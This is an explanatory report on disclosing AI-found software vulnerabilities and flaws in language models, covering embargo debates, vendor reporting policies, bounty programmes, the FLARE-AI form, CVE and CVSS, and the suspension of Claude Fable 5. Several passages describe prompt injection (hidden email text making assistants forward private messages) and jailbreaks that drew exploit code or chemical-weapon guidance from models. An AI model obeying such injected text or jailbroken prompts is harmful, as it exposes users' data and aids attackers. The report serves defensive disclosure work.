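The claim about faster fixes has less support so far. The Zero Day Initiative's median has not fallen, and in the most recent quarter it rose to 148 days, though from only 28 cases. Chrome is an exception, but Google pays a large team to work on it. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 Chrome's median time to fix an outside report was 36 to 45 days overall and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

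### Maintainers who would drop secrecy

Some open-source maintainers would go further than Anthropic. Stanley (2026) opened a debate on a security mailing list on 28 April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. His projects were receiving so many reports from people using language models that he was tempted to assume others could easily find the same vulnerabilities, and to stop handling them under embargo (keeping them secret until an agreed date). He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret patch might reveal it.

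In a reply, Bachmeyer (2026) reasoned that keeping an embargo takes effort and can delay the patch. Meanwhile, another well-meaning researcher who runs the same tool will send the maintainers a duplicate report, and a criminal who runs it will start attacking while they are still keeping the secret. He suggested that the project treat duplicates as a sign that a vulnerability is already half public, drop the embargo and hurry to fix it. Another participant pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that look up internet addresses, who faced similar floods of reports and seemed to agree with Stanley.

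The main opposition came from ROI AI, a firm that had been reporting vulnerabilities. It argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while publication adds pressure and helps attackers. Shephard (2026), who posted from the firm's address, said three of his recent reports had turned out to be critical.

Stanley's rule of thumb is too broad, because some vulnerabilities are hard to find even with a model. The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, for example, took a long and expensive search. A bug that appears in the first cheap run is a much better candidate for immediate publication. Finders could help by stating in each report how much searching it took.

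### The PHP vulnerabilities and OpenAI's plan

A case from 2026 shows that different people can find the same vulnerability and that it is hard to keep one secret. In August, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. A second firm, Wiz, independently found the same vulnerability and another one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Attackers could use the two vulnerabilities to run their own code on other people's websites.

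PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and several security companies spent two months preparing patches and other protections. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that they nearly kept the matter quiet until the patches were out, but the process broke down at the last moment. On 21 October, companies around the world rushed to install the patches. Many websites had already gone offline as a precaution, so some users can act on a warning before they have a patch, even if it means taking their sites down.

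OpenAI drew on this experience for a five-stage plan for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the vulnerability and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
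3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about a vulnerability early. They consider how many others an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The plan sets no deadline, and OpenAI has asked for advice on how long the period should be. The group would reconsider its timetable if the vulnerability leaked or attackers began to use it.

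Early notice protects more users on the day of release, but every organisation that receives it could leak it. If each had a 0.5% chance of doing so, the risk of a leak would be about 5% with ten organisations and about 39% with a hundred. A shorter period reduces the risk of both leaks and rediscovery, but leaves less time to prepare. The PHP group had far more help than most projects get, and still took twice as long as Anthropic will normally allow for a vulnerability of that severity.

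### The burden on volunteers

Deadlines became popular as a way to press companies that could have worked faster. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a deadline does not give them more hours. When it launched its Patch the Planet programme in June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that many maintainers already had to sort through more reports, and faster, with the same time and resources. Lbath and colleagues compiled the results of several programmes:

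| Source of reports | Vulnerabilities reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Google's AI agent Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |

The programmes that sent a few hundred reports or fewer got nearly all of them fixed, while those that sent thousands got a smaller share fixed. The programmes also differ in the software they examined and the quality of their reports, and maintainers have had less time to deal with the newest ones. Still, few bulk reports led to fixes even before language models arrived. Within 90 days, maintainers had fixed only 26% of the reports from an older automated tool for testing the Linux kernel.

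Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include guidance, and a patch where possible, with each report, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It has not always enforced its existing deadline. Some severe vulnerabilities that it reported more than 90 days ago are still secret, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

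A 30-day deadline is demanding but reasonable for a company with a paid security team. If the maintainer is a volunteer with 50 reports waiting, attackers may read about the vulnerability before anyone has written a patch. A finder that can search thousands of projects automatically is better able than the volunteer to confirm reports and propose fixes. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders do both for every report, and that funders and bounty programmes spend more on reviewing and patching than on finding more vulnerabilities.

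## Reporting flaws in language models

A researcher who finds a vulnerability in PHP knows whom to tell, and can turn to CERT/CC if nobody answers. Someone who finds a flaw in a language model first has to work out whether any company will accept a report of it, which depends on the company and, even more, on the kind of flaw.

### Which flaws vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the names from the market research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, a page on a bug bounty platform and a policy on the company's own website. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

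Companies that provide models did better. 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. A person who notices a flaw in a small company's chatbot may therefore have more success reporting it to the developer of the underlying model, if the small company reveals which model it uses.

Some policies list the kinds of flaw that the company will or won't accept:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
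|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucinations | 7 | 1 (14%) |

These percentages have small denominators. The ten vendors that expressly accept prompt injection are less than 4% of the 264, and the three that accept jailbreaks are about 1%. (The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one in seven is 14%.)

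Vendors rejected reports for several reasons. Eight wanted to see a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google said a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and OpenAI said such problems "cannot be fixed directly". None of these objections would have applied to Quillbill's flaw, which suggests that vendors still judge reports by the standards of ordinary software.

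Piao and colleagues call 46 of the vendors proactive because they tell researchers how to report AI flaws, though some offer only an email address and don't pay for reports. They call another 115 silent because these vendors accept vulnerability reports but have not adapted their policies to AI. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. For example, the code editor Cursor has a policy that doesn't mention AI, but it has repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. The remaining 103 vendors are classed as restrictive and consist of the 96 without any reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

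The policies have also lagged behind research and events. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model by querying it, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The paper dates a note on prompt injection by the software company Asana to 2020, which is hard to believe because Willison coined the term in September 2022.

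To compare policies with real harm, Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about these problems. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the incidents come largely from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about stolen email. The study also relies on written policies, which may differ from how companies treat the reports they get.

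### What the largest developers offer

OpenAI and Anthropic have opened new programmes since the study's data ended in August 2025. OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of serious safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, so the stranger's email to the office assistant would qualify. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it also covers OpenAI's own agents when they carry out forbidden actions on the company's website at scale.

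ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns for the most dangerous ones. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications only from 23 April to 22 June, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five forbidden biology questions without setting off the moderation system.

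Anthropic also has a programme for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which people must apply to join and which requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The company has a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it set up for Fable 5 after the model's suspension in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that anyone can submit a jailbreak through this channel without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

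Google's bounty programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company distinguishes, according to Longpre and colleagues, and Google sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. They can also file a legal complaint, though Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither option has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know.

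Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes too. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

An overworked team could explain one unanswered email, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies fear liability, since a record showing that a developer knew about a danger could later help someone sue. If they are right, a developer may prefer to leave reports unread.

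### Secrecy and the danger of publishing

Anthropic's private programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its express consent, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. So participants can't safely tell the public that a model failed, or how long the developer took to respond. It is also unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

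Some secrecy about jailbreaks is sensible, because anyone can paste a published one into a chatbot and, until the developer blocks it, get answers the chatbot is meant to refuse. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software becomes less dangerous as customers install the patch, but a jailbreak can stay useful to attackers after the developer fixes it. It may still work on another developer's model, or on downloaded weights that the developer can't update.

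That is a reason to keep the prompt secret, but not the fact that somebody found one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This seems clearly better than the present terms, because the dangerous details would stay secret and outsiders could see how often safeguards fail. They also want year-round programmes and published criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, with an appeal to an independent expert.

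Both authors search for jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so they have an interest in better reporting channels. Their account of the confidentiality terms doesn't depend on that interest. Their claim that outside pressure explains Anthropic's openness about cyberattack jailbreaks is less convincing. The channel for these jailbreaks did follow the US government's reported intervention over Fable 5, but even without outside pressure, a company could reasonably keep instructions for chemical weapons more secret than a way to get help with hacking.

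Strict terms may also keep good testers away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter on Hacker News wrote that the work suited them but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments aren't enough to tell how many people stayed out. Those who stay out have no approved way to report a biological jailbreak to OpenAI, so some will post it on social media.

Independent testers can set their own rules. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance notice of a flaw if people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, attackers could reproduce it and do real harm soon, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks among these flaws and treats most other bad behaviour separately. Its rule would give a developer time to block a prompt that gets a model to explain how to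 make nerve agents, even though such a prompt doesn't fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability well.

### Google's case against jailbreak programmes

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

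Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic blocked the technique reported in Fable 5 within about two weeks, but AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Google is right that a programme meant to find and remove every jailbreak will fail. But engineers can't block a technique they have never heard of, and each one they block takes attackers some time to replace. Google's argument is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it does little to justify giving researchers nowhere to describe one.

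### One report for many recipients

Many flaws affect more than one developer's models, because the models have similar designs and training data. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises the remedies they proposed with 32 co-authors in 2025. The group wanted a standard report, legal protection for researchers, and bounties that cover safety as well as security. They also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone it concerns, from suppliers of training data to app makers, and to the public after a delay.

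The standard report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, the researcher should also state how often it appears. Unlike a single screenshot, a report that the hidden email worked 30 times in 100 lets the developer test whether a change has reduced the rate.

FLARE-AI grew out of this work. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve existing reporting systems and found that three accepted anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Between June and August 2025, the team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted plenty of detail. The team compromised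 on six required questions and up to 30 in all.

To see what the new system changes, suppose a researcher discovers that one line of hidden text in an email makes assistants from three developers forward private messages. The forms in the survey show how much she has to fill in:

| Form | Required questions | All questions | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Anthropic's |
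| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | Google's |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | OpenAI's |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Any |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Any |

She can use the old route, which means filling in the three developers' forms, with 17 or 18 required questions in total, and accepting three sets of terms. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, so reporting to three might take a few hours, which is tedious but bearable.

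Timing is a harder problem. If one developer blocks the attack and announces it first, attackers learn about a line of text that still works on the other two assistants, so the researcher has to persuade three competitors to agree on a date. If she tells only one, the others may never hear. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

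With FLARE-AI, the researcher starts by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no, yes and no, which makes hers a vulnerability report. After she names the three assistants and describes the attack, the site preselects their developers and the relevant coordinators as recipients. She can change the selection or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves than a central store of unrepaired flaws would be.

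If she includes CERT/CC, her report enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's staff and the university's AI security response team then review the report. They can look for other products with the same weakness, arrange disclosure with all the vendors, issue CVE identifiers and publish a note for users. The researcher no longer has to handle the negotiation herself, which is a bigger improvement than the shorter form.

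The new route would help less with reports of jailbreaks, because CERT/CC's experience is in security vulnerabilities and several developers refuse jailbreak reports. Software can deliver a report to those developers, but it won't help unless someone there reads it.

The Fable 5 case shows how one developer may learn something that concerns others. Anthropic tested the reported behaviour on other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of an attack. The other models may have given this help without a jailbreak, so the test does not prove that the models share one. Still, a coordinator who received the original report could have asked all three developers whether they wanted their models to give this help.

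### FLARE-AI since its launch

The demo launched with delivery to only a few organisations, so our researcher might still have to send her report to the three developers herself. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. There appears to be no public count of the reports sent through it, and no public record of a developer crediting a fix to one. The evidence that it works comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The team used those sessions to remove confusing terms and add missing options, but could not use them to test whether reports lead to faster repairs.

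In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, worries that a system for reporting AI flaws may attract a flood of reports about minor problems, and says it needs the backing of organisations that people trust. The curl project's experience with worthless bug reports makes the first worry plausible. A tool that sends one report to twelve recipients can make twelve teams waste time on a bad one. A coordinator who checks reports before passing them on would help, but that work needs funding.

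Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearinghouse handle reports of flaws. It would check who is submitting each report, judge the danger by one standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited period to respond before the researcher could publish. The participating companies would jointly fund rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each developer took to fix them. CERT/CC already does much of this for software, but the joint fund and the public comparison of developers would be new. The companies slowest to fix jailbreaks would have the least reason to join.

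A government could supply the authority, and perhaps some of the money. In June 2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill in the US House that would have NIST write standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database of the reports. Knight reports that FLARE-AI's team advised on the bill. But government backing doesn't guarantee trust. Gold Eagle is the US government's new programme for coordinating vulnerabilities, and Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found experts who thought the government's promises about it were overblown, though they also thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

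### Legal risks for researchers

A model's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. Jailbreaking a model usually violates its usage policy as well. If a researcher tests a model without permission, the developer can close their account, which ends the research even if no lawsuit follows.

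The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue those who do. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it covers only research into security flaws. Testing whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men may not count as security research, so a narrow definition of "vulnerability" can leave the researcher without the policy's protection.

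Copyright law adds another uncertainty. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian refused a further exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The US Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from the companies' control of their own services and not from the ban on breaking locks. This advice suggests that an ordinary jailbreak doesn't violate the ban, but researchers still depend on the companies' permission.

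Companies can give that permission through a safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. In their 2025 proposal, Longpre, Appel and their co-authors include wording that developers can adopt. Under it, a company promises not to take legal action unless it has evidence that a researcher broke its testing rules. They also want researchers protected from punitive account bans, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

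A company's safe harbor promise may not clearly cover someone who reports a jailbreak if its policy excludes jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. It also binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests Claude inside another company's product may need permission from both. No company can authorise someone to possess child sexual abuse material, and possessing it can be illegal even as evidence of a flaw. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had guidance on this.

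New state laws have not given researchers legal protection, even when they use AI models to test other software. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four of the bills have become law. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which include cyberattacks in most of the bills. Disclose.io infers that developers will have another reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from a tester whose client has authorised the work. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so the developer does not have to plan for authorised tests. But the developer may still refuse the request or close the tester's account.

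## Identifiers, databases and severity scores

Customers, government agencies and makers of security tools still need to know which software flaw has been reported, and how urgent it is, after the report reaches the vendor. A CVE identifier gives the flaw a name, and a CVSS score rates its severity. AI developers are now drafting a similar score for jailbreaks, while the systems they are copying from software security have problems with funding and with the volume of reported flaws.

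### One flaw with many names

In 1996, attackers were breaking into websites through phf, a sample phone-book program that came with popular web server software. A visitor who added a certain character to a search could run commands on the server. CERT/CC called the flaw "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code" in its advisory, Cisco's security product listed it as "HTTP - cgi-phf", and a message on Bugtraq was titled "PHF Attacks - Fun and games for the whole family". An administrator who used all three sources might count three flaws, or fix one and worry about the other two. Buyers could not compare two scanning tools by the number of flaws each detected, because the makers counted differently.

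David Mann and Steve Christey of MITRE proposed a common list of vulnerabilities in January 1999, and it opened that September with 321 entries. The phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. The number is useful because an advisory, a scanner's report and a patch can all include it, so people and programs can match them. It contains no information about how dangerous the flaw is or how to fix it.

### From identifier to database entry

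By August 2026, more than 530 numbering authorities could assign identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Some are vendors, and others cover products whose makers are not authorities, as GitHub does for open-source projects. Most of this work is voluntary. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that the program added nearly 23,500 records in six months of 2025, and that US taxpayers paid to create only 9.6% of them.

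The National Vulnerability Database copies each new record within about an hour. NIST's contract analysts then "enrich" it, as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes. They add a CVSS score, a CWE class, links to other sources, and a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions. A company's scanner can use that statement to detect servers running a vulnerable version. Writing the statement takes most of the analysts' time because they often have to enter product names in NIST's dictionary by hand.

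The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, kept by CISA, is a much shorter list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA set up the catalog in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by fixed dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### The score of Log4Shell

In December 2021, the public learned of a vulnerability in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. If a log message contained text in a certain format, Log4j treated it as an instruction to contact another computer, and could then load and run code from there. Programs often log text from strangers, such as the name someone types into a login form, so an attacker could take over a server by typing one line. The vulnerability's identifier is CVE-2021-44228, but most people call it Log4Shell.

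To calculate a base score under CVSS 3.1, a rater answers eight questions. Seven answers have numerical weights, and the eighth, on scope, determines which formula applies.

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
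| Does another user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component's own authority (scope)? | Yes | – |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915.
2. Calculate the impact, using the formula for damage that spreads: 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.05.
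3. Calculate the exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.
4. Add the two and multiply by 1.08, again because the damage spreads: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) ≈ 10.7. The scale stops at 10, so the score is 10.0.

If the damage could not spread, the score would be 9.8. Quillbill's flaw gets 6.5 because the attacker needs a login and can only read data. The designers chose the weights by judging how much each answer should matter, so a flaw that scores 10 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 5.

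### What the base score leaves out

The main criticism of CVSS is that its eight questions don't cover whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether the vulnerable machine is connected to the internet. Users can adjust the base score for these factors, but most never do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research in which choosing what to patch by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

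Other systems supply some of the missing information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. In June 2026, CISA stopped requiring federal agencies to set priorities by CVSS score. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies must now consider four factors, including whether the public can reach the system and whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog.

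Raters also disagree about the answers. The inspector general's office had pairs of its own specialists independently score 69 vulnerabilities, and the pairs agreed on all eight answers for only eight of them (12%). Requiring all eight answers to match makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If two raters agreed on each question 77% of the time, they would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time, and many of their final scores would still be close. But even one different answer can change the rating. A rater who reasons that anybody can sign up as a Quillbill customer might answer that the attacker needs no privileges, which would raise the score from 6.5 to 7.5 and the rating from medium to high.

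Reports written with AI are a new source of error. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, a speaker from NVIDIA warned that such reports can inflate severity, particularly when someone simply asks a model for a score. Models may do better if they answer the scoring questions one at a time and the formula is used to calculate the score.

### The funding scare of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, CVE users learned from a MITRE letter that the program's funding might end the next day. MITRE ran the program under a $57.8 million contract with CISA that nobody had renewed. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Vendors would have kept finding flaws but would soon have had no common way to name them.

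CISA extended the contract by 11 months that evening, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025). Hartman, a senior CISA official, later said there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". That may be true, but it is not very reassuring, since an administrative failure would also have stopped new records.

Several members of CVE's board responded by announcing a non-profit CVE Foundation. They wanted it to take over the program so that CVE would no longer depend on one government. CISA objected in September, arguing that a private owner would have conflicts of interest because companies have reason to keep their own flaws quiet. Board members replied anonymously that the US government was only one of about 470 contributors and did not set the program's policy.

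On 21 January 2026, the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March" (longform.social, 2026). CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that CVE seemed to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. This makes another sudden lapse less likely, but the program still depends on one agency of one government, which was the foundation's original complaint.

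### More entries than analysts

NVD's trouble began with a contract too. In January 2021, a larger company bought the firm that supplied NIST's analysts. Only small businesses could hold the contract, so the firm could not compete for the next one. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but had no replacement ready when the contract lapsed in February 2024. CISA, which had been paying about half of NVD's costs, also ended its funding. Enrichment almost stopped, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

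In May 2024, NIST promised to clear the backlog in its National Vulnerability Database by the end of September. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000. Instead, the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had no strategic plan for the database. For 34% of entries in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which matter most, enrichment took more than one working day.

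The auditors also found that CISA had started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, using the same contractor as NIST. In at least 21,000 cases by the end of 2025, both agencies had done the same task on the same vulnerability. This wasted about $200,000, a small sum compared with the size of the problem. Better management would have prevented the collapse of 2024, but probably not the shortage of analysts that followed.

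Submissions to CVE rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. The auditors expect more than 60,000 new entries in 2026, or more than 5,000 a month. NIST would have to match its best month every month to keep the backlog from growing.

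In April 2026, after seeing a draft of the audit, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry promptly and began to do so only for priority entries, such as those in the KEV catalog. It moved all other backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular entry.

NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the entry has supplied one. Nearly 80% of numbering authorities were supplying scores by August 2025, and many of these authorities are vendors rating their own products. NIST officials told the auditors that such scores may be biased but offered no evidence, so the auditors recommended that analysts spend their time on other work. That seems right as long as somebody still compares a sample of vendors' scores with independent ones.

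In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), a notice from the US standards body, lists seven subjects for comment, including which tasks AI could do without human review, how to catch faulty repairs written by AI, and whether the identifiers, product names and severity scores are still adequate. Comments closed on 13 October.

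### AI companies as numbering authorities

Some of the many new vulnerability reports come from AI companies searching other people's software. By August 2026, the CVE Program had made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary numbering authorities so they could assign identifiers to some of the vulnerabilities their models find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the rules for the six-month trial.

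Suppose Anthropic's model had found the flaw in Quillbill. A person at Anthropic would have to validate the finding and provide evidence that others can reproduce. If Quillbill's vendor were a numbering authority, Anthropic could not assign an identifier. The vendor is not one, so Anthropic would have to tell the vendor that it may go to any authority. If no other authority had acted after 72 hours, Anthropic could assign the identifier and publish the record, but it would still have to follow a disclosure process that avoids exposing users before a patch is ready. It should also propose a fix where feasible.

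Under one rule, meant to keep out trivial entries, a company should not assign an identifier if an attack would work only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. A company that may want to advertise its model's discoveries is therefore expected to discard some of them. The pilot ends with a formal review, which could compare how often each company's records are duplicates or mistakes.

Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's work on vulnerability response, told a conference in August that the CVE program "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a CVE board member who works at Intel, said she did not think it could keep up, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

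### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Every published software vulnerability gets an identifier and a severity score, though they may be late or imperfect. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had to deal with a jailbreak that had no identifier or severity score.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

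Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating an attack. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calls this the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

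The directive did not mention US citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also says the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak at once and take the model offline.

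Anthropic later reproduced the findings with less capable models, and even its small model Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration attack. This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and testing only those tasks cannot show what else the technique might have made possible. The government may have worried about that, though its letter gave no details.

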